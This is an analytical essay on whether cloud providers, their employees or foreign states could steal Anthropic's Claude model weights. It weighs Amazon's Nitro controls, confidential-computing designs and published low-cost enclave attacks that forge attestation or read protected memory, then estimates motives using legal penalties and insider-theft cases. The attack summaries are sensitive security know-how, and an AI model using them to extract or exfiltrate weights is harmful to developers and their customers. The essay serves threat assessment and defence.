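Microsoft's use of escorts was company policy, so no control on individual employees would have prevented it. The same limit applies to Nitro. Amazon's servers run only software that Amazon has tested and signed, but Amazon decides what to sign. It could sign a future version with a command for reading memory and release it through the official deployment service. That would be consistent with the last of the seven claims but would break the second, that no administrative command can reach customer content. Redford and Kuan recognise this when they decline to give any assurance about later changes to the technology or the policy, whether Amazon makes them by choice or under compulsion.

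Executives who wanted such a change would still need engineers to write it and others to review it, and it would then go through tests and a deployment system that keeps records. They could hide its purpose from most of these people by calling it a diagnostic tool, but any of them might ask questions. They could also limit the change to a few servers, although Redford and Kuan say the design forbids special software versions for individual machines. Nitro thus makes a sanctioned theft slower and riskier than it would be if executives could quietly order one administrator to do it.

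The trail would be in Amazon's records, where Anthropic could not see it. The Nitro development team itself creates and manages the log of administrative commands. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers log every access to customers' data, including access by the provider itself, keep the logs for at least six months, and let customers see them free of charge. That would help a great deal against employees who break the rules, but a company willing to rewrite its own servers' software could presumably leave its own entries out.

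A developer could get around this problem if the machine could prove which software it was running. Liguori says that Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments within a rented machine, can do this through attestation, a report signed by the hardware. Amazon offers them mainly to protect data from a customer's own operators and software. They run on hardware that Amazon designed, so a developer who suspects Amazon would be relying on Amazon's own chip for evidence against the company. A report signed by a different company's chip would be more convincing, as long as the host's technicians, who have physical access to the chip, cannot tamper with it.

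## Whether chip-level encryption stops someone who can touch the machine

A host can rewrite the software on its own servers, so a developer that distrusts the host needs protection that doesn't depend on that software. Confidential computing builds this protection into the processor, which encrypts a program's memory with keys the host's software never receives and uses attestation to prove which program it is running. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

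### How a developer could send weights to a host it does not trust

The paper that Habryka relied on, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), describes how to run a model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. The design keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside an enclave:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the file with the host. The host's staff can copy the file but can't read it.
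2. The host starts an enclave that contains a small loading program. The program holds no secrets, so both companies can inspect its source code.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code. It signs an attestation report containing this fingerprint and a new public key that belongs to the enclave.
4. The enclave sends the report to the service that holds the decryption key.
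5. If the report is satisfactory, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it. The enclave then decrypts the weights and loads the model.

According to Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the recipient of such a report has to check that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches the approved program, and that the report answers a fresh challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old report. A report that passes is evidence that the approved software started in a genuine enclave. It doesn't show that the software is free of mistakes, and it is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's system for issuing and guarding its keys.

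The weights still have to be readable while the model runs. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for models of this size. Their design therefore tries to keep the readable area very small and closed to the host. If the hardware works as intended, even an administrator with full control of the hypervisor gets nothing useful, a protection that a zero-trust network can't offer.

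### What the design requires of a host

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold some form of confidential computing by June 2025. In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say these products provide only "some of the guarantees" that their design needs. The accelerators are the hardest part. They must also be inside the protected area, with their debugging and measuring features switched off while the model runs. The paper's only example of an accelerator with built-in support is Nvidia's H100. A developer can attach an accelerator without such support to the processor's enclave, but the paper calls this "not airtight". It also leaves out the links between accelerators, although a large model needs many working together.

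Where the decryption key is kept matters just as much. Using the host's own key service is most convenient but would defeat the purpose. The developer can instead run its own key service, perhaps with a different cloud provider, or put the service inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's two highest security levels effectively require a key service inside an enclave.

The host also can't be the only company that builds the loading program, since the host could add a function that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the host and the model's developer each build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical.

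Habryka's inference that Anthropic's hosts fell short of this design was a reasonable guess in 2025. Anthropic presented the paper as part of technology it was "researching and building", which suggests that the design did not yet protect Claude everywhere. The wording also counts against Kasten's belief that Claude ran in a hardware-protected environment. However, neither the paper nor the announcement describes the machines that run Claude, and Anthropic may have changed them since. Other companies have begun to sell similar protection. The AI developer Cohere offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which Cohere's *Security Model* describes as protecting customers' prompts even from the operator of the infrastructure.

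A host could follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's whole design and still leave the weights exposed to someone who can physically tamper with the machine. They list physical access among the risks of the underlying hardware, and say that some of these risks may fall outside the design's threat model. They also note that RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for enclaves protected against physical attacks.

### The readable copy in the accelerator

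An accelerator keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor. Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the weights on their way into the accelerator and between accelerators in the same protected group. Jain and colleagues say that the mode controls which code can read the high-bandwidth memory but does not encrypt its contents. A physical probe on that memory could therefore read the weights unencrypted.

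Jain and colleagues are probably right that everything inside the protected region is readable because the chip's cores have to use it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, agrees. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory as well, but they measured speed and took the security guarantee as given. The question is harder to settle than it should be because the public documentation is "fragmented and incomplete", as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They had to speculate about components they could not test.

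Reading the memory with a probe would still be difficult. Server memory usually comes on removable modules, but a thief would have to open the accelerator's package to reach the memory inside it. The technical notes list this attack among the threats Nvidia's design does not cover and call it physically destructive. The memory also soon loses its contents without power, so a thief couldn't simply take the chip to a laboratory to read it. Jain and colleagues did not demonstrate such a probe, and their paper shows a gap in the protection more than a practical attack.

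They describe three positions from which someone could capture raw weights without entering the developer's software:

- **Another machine:** the attacker controls a different server or virtual machine on the same infrastructure.
- **Another accelerator:** the attacker controls a chip that shares the high-speed links but does not run the model.
- **Physical access:** the attacker can attach equipment to the server or the accelerator.

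Another customer of the host might reach either of the first two positions. The host's own staff could reach all three, depending on their jobs.

### What the protection costs

Jain and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say that confidential computing increases delay by 10 to 20 per cent, and they think this is why most models run without it. In newer tests of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, Asad and Grunseid found that the protection reduced output by about 1 to 3 per cent when they configured the software well. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 per cent on four chips. With standard software, the loss was often 30 to 40 per cent.

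Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure. But they tested carefully, running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off, and they published the bad results along with the good ones. The two estimates measure different things on different chips, so the newer one does not show that the older one was wrong.

For a developer that uses recent Nvidia chips, lost speed is no longer a very good reason to go without the protection, and the engineering work is a better one. Asad and Grunseid found that training was 10 to 13 per cent slower with the protection on, but they tested only one server with eight accelerators. Jain and colleagues write that a protected group of accelerators can't extend beyond one rack, even with Nvidia's newest system, and that if a model runs across several machines, one machine without the feature breaks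 the protection.

### Scrambling the weights

CloakLM, a scrambling method Jain and colleagues propose, loads the model's layers in random order, scatters pieces of them across the accelerator's memory, and fills the link between processor and accelerator with meaningless traffic. An attacker who copied the memory would have all the weights but would not know their order.

In one test, the researchers copied an accelerator's memory and tried to rebuild the model from it. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes in that time with it. CloakLM's extra traffic also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. CloakLM did not slow the model's answers, but a model with 30 billion parameters took about 35 seconds longer to load.

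Jain and colleagues also tested CloakLM against Hermes, the earlier attack that rebuilt a neural network from traffic between a server and its accelerator. They imitated Hermes in software because the real attack needs custom hardware. The imitation copied a small yes-or-no classifier perfectly when CloakLM was not in use. With CloakLM, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

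These results are promising but fall far short of the researchers' stated goal of making it cost more to rebuild a model than to train one from scratch. Eight hours of trying one method is weak evidence of what a rival AI company could do with months and a large supply of chips. The tests used cards with about a quarter of a B200's memory and models of at most 30 billion parameters.

CloakLM is also poorly suited to defending against a hostile host, because the host's engineers may already control the hypervisor and firmware it depends on. Anyone who can read the map of where each piece of the model went could undo the scrambling. Running CloakLM inside an enclave would stop the host's ordinary software from reading the map, but the defence would then depend on the enclave.

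### Three cheap attacks on server processors

Two groups of academics published three attacks on enclaves in September and October 2025, all using inexpensive equipment fitted inside a server. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the cost of the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, at between $50 and $1,000.

KU Leuven reports that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham used Battering RAM to extract sensitive information from protected Intel and AMD servers. They said the attack leaves no trace and that an attacker could get access through data-centre maintenance staff, among other routes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap to get a signing key that let them forge attestation reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe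 how the same group then extended its work to newer servers.

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost | Hardware affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | sensitive data from protected memory | under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | a key for forging Intel attestation reports, in under 45 minutes | under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory |
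| TEE.fail | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine | under $1,000 | recent Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory |

According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two earlier attacks worked on its third-generation Xeon processors, and the TEE.fail attack applies to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. They note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Mainly serious laboratories could afford that, but the new version is cheap enough for a curious technician.

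The researchers demonstrated all three attacks on server processors, and none of the attacks read weights from an accelerator's memory. TEE.fail still affects accelerators, because Nvidia's protection relies on an enclave in the Intel or AMD processor beside them. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation using a report from a different computer, while their own programs, including a front end for a language model, ran without protection. They did not take a commercial model's weights.

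For a developer, this may be worse than the gap in the accelerator's memory. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key service releases the decryption key to any machine that sends a convincing report. A host that could forge reports might get the key on a machine it fully controls, without opening an accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed forged attestation among the risks a few months earlier. A developer could add other checks before releasing the key, so the result does not prove that every confidential service is open to its host.

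### The makers' reply

After TEE.fail, Intel said it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also indicated to the researchers that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

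The chipmakers' position is reasonable for most cloud customers, who worry more about intruders and other tenants than about Amazon itself. They can rely on the host to control physical access to the machines. A developer that buys confidential computing because it distrusts the host can't rely on it for that. Chuang and colleagues wrote that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

The countermeasures they describe have the same limitation. After the attacks, some services began to check that a processor was in a reputable cloud provider's data centre, or to accept only specific processors known to be in secure locations. These checks make sense for blockchain networks, where a stranger might run a server at home, but they would not help a developer that suspects Amazon, since Amazon's processors are in Amazon's data centres.

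The replies also suggest that Intel's and AMD's enclaves alone don't meet RAND's requirement for SL4 and SL5, because that requirement includes protection against physical attacks. The locks and cameras around the server have to provide the rest of that protection, and the host controls them.

### Whether a mildly sophisticated team could do it

Habryka claimed that a mildly sophisticated security team with unlimited access to the hardware could read Claude's weights from a typical rack while the model was running. Whether he was right depends mostly on whether the rack uses confidential computing.

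If a machine doesn't use chip-level encryption, an insider who can touch it can probably read the model weights. Cohere says that without this protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in a host machine's memory. The weights also cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted when the model loads. Amazon says its Nitro System blocks its operators from getting in through software, but a team with unlimited access could attack the hardware instead.

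The best objection is about scale. Jain and colleagues rebuilt 11 gigabytes, while a leading model may take up terabytes spread over many chips, and nobody has publicly shown a theft of that size from a working rack. A team might also have to take servers out of service, which the developer could notice, although servers fail often enough that the team could blame a routine fault. These obstacles would slow the team down but seem unlikely to stop competent engineers with plenty of time and the owner's permission.

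Whether confidential computing stops an attack depends on who is on the attacking team. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail requires both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. A technician at a large host would typically have only physical access, and an engineer who manages the software may never enter the building. A former state hacker in either job would need to gain the other kind of access or find an accomplice. Executives could assign one person from each group to work together.

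The skill required is harder to judge. Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could build the equipment, but the researchers themselves are specialists. They also had to discover the attack, and repeating published work is usually much easier. Their results were already public when Habryka made his argument in November 2025. A sanctioned team could plausibly use them against a protected rack of Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia accelerators. Opening a running accelerator and reading its memory directly would be a far more demanding project, well beyond "mildly sophisticated".

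Habryka's claim is therefore reasonably sound for the sanctioned operation he had in mind. It is much weaker for lone employees, especially if the host separates physical work from software work. This is compatible with Karnofsky's guess that people who can only log in would find theft quite difficult.

Specialists also treat the problem as unsolved. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere. The participants ranked using confidential computing fourth in importance among the tasks ahead, and designing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, although the paper went through independent review to guard against this conflict of interest.

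### When the host designs the chip

If Amazon rents out a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia accelerators, it owns the machine but shares control of it with Intel and Nvidia, because a valid attestation report needs keys that trace back to them. To forge a report, Amazon's executives would have to extract a key, as the academics did, or persuade someone at Intel or Nvidia to help.

Claude also runs on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which remove much of this separation because the host designs the accelerator and writes its firmware. If the host also controls the keys for signing attestation reports, someone with authority over those keys could produce a valid report for an unprotected machine without physically tampering with any hardware.

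Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model doesn't handle this case well. It allows the developer and the host to distrust each other, but the host must guarantee that the signing key stays secret and that the hardware measures the software correctly. The developer has little reason to trust that guarantee if the host is the suspected thief. The paper also warns that attackers might plant hidden functions in a supplier's hardware or software. A host that makes its own chips could do this without breaking into a supplier.

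These options would need different numbers of people. A hidden function in the chip would take years and would have to get past many engineers. Special firmware would be quicker, but someone would still have to write and sign it. Misusing a signing key might require only the few people who control it, and a careful company would divide that control among them. None of this is evidence that Amazon or Google has done any of these things.

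A chip designed by the host could protect against a lone employee as well as an Nvidia chip could, or better. Working for the chip's maker does not by itself let a technician sign a false report. Amazon and Google also control the whole machine, so they could add physical protection that Intel and AMD leave to their customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not mention Trainium or the TPU in their paper, so it can't be used to judge whether these chips can support the full design.

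A small company that rents out Nvidia chips may have weaker guards and less experienced security staff than Google, but it can't sign Nvidia's attestation reports. Google's executives could be in a stronger position to deceive a developer, even though Google may be much better at stopping its own employees.

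## Whether anyone at a cloud provider would attempt the theft

A cloud provider's executives have the best chance of getting weights out of its data centres, but also the most to lose if the theft is discovered. An employee who acts alone risks their career and perhaps prison. A foreign state that has recruited an employee risks much less, because the employee bears most of the danger. Nobody can measure how likely any of them is to try, but the law and some past cases make some guesses more plausible than others.

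### Habryka's 6 per cent

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka thought it about 50 per cent likely that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of a sanctioned operation, a theft that the host's executives order or cover up. He thought it about 6 per cent likely that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

Habryka is an outsider, and he did not show how he reached these guesses. If the three hosts are equally likely to try, 6 per cent for the group is about 2 per cent for each. At 6 per cent a year, the chance over five years would be about 27 per cent, but Habryka thought the temptation could grow quickly as models became more valuable. A year without a scandal is very weak evidence against his estimate, because he considered that outcome 94 per cent likely and a successful theft might stay secret.

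Holden Karnofsky doubted that executives would agree to such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable than it was in 2025. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told Habryka in an exchange on X that the chance that Microsoft had any team attacking its own American customers was roughly zero. He argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, and that it would send executives to prison and permanently damage the company, so nobody would treat it as a business calculation. Habryka answered that executives under enough pressure do sometimes commit felonies.

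Hodak is probably right that no such department exists. But a host that employs former state hackers could pick a team from its own security staff for a single operation, so the lack of a standing team would give a developer little protection.

### What American law threatens

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't have it. Model weights almost certainly qualify. An individual who steals a trade secret faces up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine on each count, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The maximum rises to 15 years and $5 million for economic espionage, which requires a connection to a foreign state. A rival company that stole weights for its own use would normally face only the trade-secret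 charge.

A company convicted of the lesser charge can be fined up to three times the value of the secret, including the research costs it avoided. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which Hodak mentioned, mainly concerns civil lawsuits. It lets the owner ask a court to seize stolen files without warning the other side, and claim extra damages of up to twice the loss. It also protects employees who reveal a secret to the authorities in confidence to report a suspected crime, so a host could not lawfully use its confidentiality agreements to punish an engineer for doing that.

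For a very large host, fines may be the least serious of these threats. If a court valued the weights at $10 billion, the maximum criminal fine would be $30 billion, or 1 per cent of the value of a $3 trillion company. Prison would matter more to the executives, and customers' reactions more to the company.

### The break-even sum

Habryka gave Hodak an example in which theft would be profitable. Suppose 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Anthropic's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 per cent of the company's value. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the theft has an expected loss only if discovery would cost the company more than 30 per cent of its value.

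The theft raises the company's expected value if *v* × *d* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *v* is the share of the company's value that depends on having the best model, *d* is how much the theft raises the chance of having it, *p* is the chance that the theft is discovered, and *L* is the share of the company's value lost if it is discovered. The first row of the table is Habryka's example, and the other rows change his inputs.

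| Value that depends on the best model | Increase in the chance of having it | Chance of discovery | Expected gain | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 points | 10% | 3% | more than 30% |
| 30% | 10 points | 50% | 3% | more than 6% |
| 30% | 10 points | 3% | 3% | no loss is large enough |
| 10% | 10 points | 10% | 1% | more than 10% |
| 10% | 5 points | 30% | 0.5% | more than about 1.7% |

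All of these inputs are guesses. Habryka thought the bet looked poor for Microsoft in 2025, but he claimed that his inputs could become realistic within months. His 10 points seem high for a single theft, because developers replace their best models often and a stolen copy soon falls behind. The chance of discovery is the hardest input to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. A host that felt almost certain the theft would stay secret could justify it on these terms, whatever the penalty.

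### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats the company as a single investor, but particular people would have to order the theft, and they could go to prison for it. That should make them more cautious than the sum implies. But the head of a failing AI division might lose the job without a better model, and could gain personally from the theft even if it were a bad gamble for shareholders.

A theft also needs accomplices. If 20 people know about it and each independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, the chance that it comes out within five years is about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and participants have a strong reason to keep quiet, though some of those who know may not have taken part.

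The chance of discovery also rises with the gain. A host would profit most by selling the stolen model as its own or building its next product on it. Both uses would involve many engineers who might ask where the model came from, and customers might notice that it answers like Claude. A few researchers could study the copy with much less risk of discovery, but the host would gain much less. A host would therefore struggle to get Habryka's 10-point advantage with only his 10 per cent chance of discovery.

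A cloud provider caught stealing a customer's model weights would face a fine and lose that customer's business. Its other customers, including banks, hospitals and governments, would also have to ask whether it had read their data.

Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic. At the offer price, a theft that reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth would take about $32 billion off Amazon's stake. Share ownership gives much less protection against SpaceX, which did not buy shares in the private sale alongside Anthropic's listing, though SpaceX does have a large contract with Anthropic to lose. Habryka's 6 per cent figure did not cover SpaceX.

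A rival also has easier ways to catch up. It can hire a developer's researchers or train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. The White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Distillation doesn't produce an exact copy, and it usually breaks the developer's terms of use. But a host that already trains frontier models, as Google does, would have little reason to risk prison for an exact copy.

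Most of these omitted factors make a sanctioned theft less attractive. Habryka's 6 per cent therefore looks somewhat high for Amazon and Google, unless their executives came to believe that a single model would decide their company's future.

### Volkswagen

Habryka's precedent was Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes a conspiracy that lasted nearly ten years, though some details about individual managers come from an indictment. In 2006 engineers began work on an engine for stricter American rules. When they realised they could not meet the rules and still attract enough buyers, a head of engine development let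 the project go ahead with the cheating software.

Many people must have known. In 2012 engineers explained the software to two senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 Volkswagen improved the software's ability to recognise a test and told regulators that the update would help with durability and emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy that year by testing cars on the road, but Volkswagen's staff misled the authorities for another 18 months.

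The Volkswagen case is good evidence against Hodak's view that the fear of prison and ruin is enough. Connor (2025) reports in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* that Volkswagen put the total cost at more than €30 billion. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former managers of fraud. It sentenced one, a former head of diesel development, to four and a half years in prison and gave two others suspended sentences. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies responsibility, and illness and injury have repeatedly delayed his case.

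The Volkswagen case is weaker evidence that a host would steal from a customer. Volkswagen's managers cheated to rescue a product that could not legally be sold, and they had few good alternatives. A host that falls behind in AI can buy more chips, hire people or sell someone else's model. Volkswagen also deceived regulators about its own product, whereas a host would be taking a specific file from a company that can afford good lawyers. However, the theft might stay hidden even longer than Volkswagen's cheating did, because anyone could buy a Volkswagen and test its exhaust, but nobody outside the host can check a data centre for a hidden copy of Claude.

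### Uber, Waymo and Amazon

Uber is the best-known example of a technology company that hired former spies to watch its competitors. One of them, Nick Gicinto, left the CIA in 2016 after more than a decade of recruiting sources and collecting information, according to a New York Times account republished by the NZ Herald. In 2017 Richard Jacobs, a former member of the unit that did this work, accused it of stealing trade secrets, wiretapping and hacking foreign governments. According to Fox News, Uber confirmed that its security team had watched rival executives but did not substantiate any of the claims about Waymo, Google's self-driving car business.

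Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* (2017) reports that Jacobs backtracked in court on the claim that he knew of secret tactics for stealing from Waymo. In 2021 he retracted his most damaging allegations in a letter to his former colleagues, written as part of a legal settlement, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Former Uber Employees Cleared of Illegal Spying*. The case therefore supports the claim that a large company may keep a team of former intelligence officers and use it aggressively, but it does not show such a team breaking into a rival's systems. It also shows that one unhappy colleague can easily end a unit's secrecy, even with accusations that turn out to be false.

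Waymo lost secrets to one of its own engineers, Anthony Levandowski, who took confidential files before leaving Google to found a company that Uber then bought. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and was sentenced to 18 months in prison and ordered to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Uber settled Waymo's lawsuit in 2018 for shares then worth about $245 million, or 0.34 per cent of the company.

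That percentage is about a hundredth of the loss needed to deter the theft in Habryka's example. But nobody proved that Uber had ordered the theft from Waymo, and Uber did not run Waymo's computers. A cloud provider found to have stolen from a customer would face a much worse reaction.

Amazon's Big River operation shows that a host can keep a deception going for years. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had created a company called Big River Services International, which sold goods through the websites of rivals such as eBay and Walmart. Its staff studied the rivals' prices and delivery services while hiding their connection to Amazon. They gave Amazon's executives printed reports instead of emailing them. Amazon defended this as ordinary benchmarking. Big River learned only what a genuine seller could learn and did not break into anything, so it is evidence that Amazon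 was willing to mislead competitors, but not that it would commit a serious crime against one.

A closer parallel is Amazon's treatment of the independent sellers on its website, who are also its customers. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used these sellers' private sales data to develop competing products. Amazon said its rules prohibited this. The European Commission opened a case about the use of sellers' data, and in 2022 Amazon made a binding promise not to use such data in its competing retail business, without accepting the Commission's conclusions. Copying Claude's weights would be unmistakably wrong, whereas people could argue about the use of sales data that Amazon's retail staff could reach through ordinary business systems.

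### An employee who acts alone

The closest known example of someone at a cloud provider stealing from it alone is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who had access to secrets about the machines that train and run AI models. Over about a year from May 2022, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of these secrets to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's TPU chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job at one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

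A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On the judge's view of the evidence, Ding was an entrepreneur stealing for his own company rather than a state's recruit. The Justice Department is appealing (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

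His sentence was far below the maximum. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, but gave him 12 months minus one day, a $25,000 fine and an order to repay about $189,000. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, even this prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. An engineer who took missile-detection technology from a Californian company received a much longer term of 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. For someone in Ding's position, losing a well-paid career may be a stronger deterrent than prison.

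The risk of discovery is also uncertain. Google noticed unusual activity and reported Ding (McConnell 2026, *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*), but he had already downloaded the files to his own computer by the time he resigned. He had an intern use his badge to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding behaved more blatantly than people in similar cases because he advertised Google's software and sought investors. More careful thieves may never appear in court, so the known cases probably make insiders look clumsier than they are.

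Ding copied documents that his job let him read, so he did not need a state hacker's skills. Weights in a running server would be harder to take, and they belong to a customer whose own staff may be watching. They would also be harder to use. Ding could have built a business on Google's designs, but a start-up that suddenly offered a model as good as Claude would attract questions. A lone thief would more likely need a buyer, who might make the first approach. McConnell describes criminal groups that contact dissatisfied employees on LinkedIn and offer them money, malicious software and technical support.

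How much a developer should worry depends heavily on how many people could attempt the theft. Suppose that 10,000 people would produce an average of one attempt a year. A group of 75, the middle of the range Habryka first imagined for insiders with access, would then have about a 0.75 per cent chance of producing an attempt in any year. For 2,500 people, the middle of his estimate for Karnofsky's broader definition, the chance would be about 22 per cent.

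| Assumed rate of attempts | 75 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| one per 10,000 person-years | 0.75% a year | 22% a year |
| one per 100,000 person-years | 0.075% a year | 2.5% a year |
| one per 500,000 person-years | 0.015% a year | 0.5% a year |

The last row is a very rough lower bound from Google's experience. Since 2015 prosecutors have brought at least three cases over secrets taken from the company, against Levandowski, Ding and, in early 2026, Ghandali and others, who have so far only been charged. Staff at Google's parent company worked about 1.5 million person-years in that time. The true rate must be higher, because some thefts go unnoticed or never reach a court, and most employees don't have access to anything so valuable. One per 10,000 is still a guess, and may well be too high for people who would have to defeat technical protections first. An attempt may also fail.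 Whatever the rate, cutting the group from 2,500 people to 75 removes about 97 per cent of the expected attempts, provided the remaining people are no more inclined to steal.

### An employee who works for a state

Saudi Arabia's infiltration of Twitter shows that a state can recruit technology staff for little money. According to American prosecutors, a Saudi official cultivated Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $200,000, and looked up private information about critics of the royal family. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

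The prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running. In 2015, after meeting the Saudi official, he allegedly looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts within about six months. His access let him read this data even though his job did not require it. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him. The threat of an American prison sentence does little to deter an employee if a foreign government is willing to take them in.

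The method would work on a cloud provider's staff too. If a state can find a suitable person who already has the right access, it doesn't need to train anyone or get them hired, as North Korea tries to do with its job applicants. But stealing model weights is much harder than passing on an email address or telephone number, which Twitter's employees could read on a screen, so a recruit would probably need the state's technical help. Given what a leading model costs to develop, a state could afford to pay far more than Abouammo received.

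The United States has begun to punish the companies that benefit from such thefts. A 2022 law requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or profit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026, against the Russian broker that bought hacking tools from Peter Williams, as National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains. In October it sanctioned Ding's company and four others, including the start-up investor MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Sanctions could worry a company that hopes to do business with Americans but pose little threat to an intelligence service.

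States therefore seem likelier than a host's executives to attempt the theft. They have less to lose and long experience of recruiting people, and some of them cannot train a comparable model themselves. Distillation is a cheaper alternative, but it only imitates the outputs that a model's safeguards allow. A state that wanted the model's hacking abilities without those safeguards would have more reason to try to steal the weights.

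Former state hackers who now work for a cloud provider would be obvious recruits for a foreign intelligence service, and Project Raven showed that some former operatives will work for another government. But former state hackers are also the most likely to recognise a recruitment attempt, and many of them know whom to tell. A foreign service might do better to recruit an ordinary administrator who is in debt or has relatives in the service's country, and supply the hacking expertise itself.

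## Which defences are adequate against which attacker

Most controls in a cloud data centre can be overridden by someone with enough authority at the host, so a developer can judge them only after deciding which attacker they are meant to stop. For example, a camera above a server is a serious obstacle to a technician who wants to tamper with the machine, but does little to stop the host's chief executive, who can have the recording deleted.

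### A rule for deciding which controls count

A control counts as a defence against an attacker only if that attacker can neither switch it off nor falsify its reports. By this rule, most of a host's own controls are defences against a lone employee. A technician normally can't edit the door records, approve her own access requests or change the software on Amazon's servers. The organisers of a sanctioned operation can have all of this done, because the people who run the doors, approvals and software work for them.

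An employee recruited or placed by a state has no more power over the host's controls than a colleague in the same job. But the state can recruit a second person in a better position, or supply a tool that disables a control, so the developer can depend on fewer of those controls.

A security control can fail because the attacker owns the company that makes it. RAND cites Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and so gained access to classified information from dozens of countries for decades.

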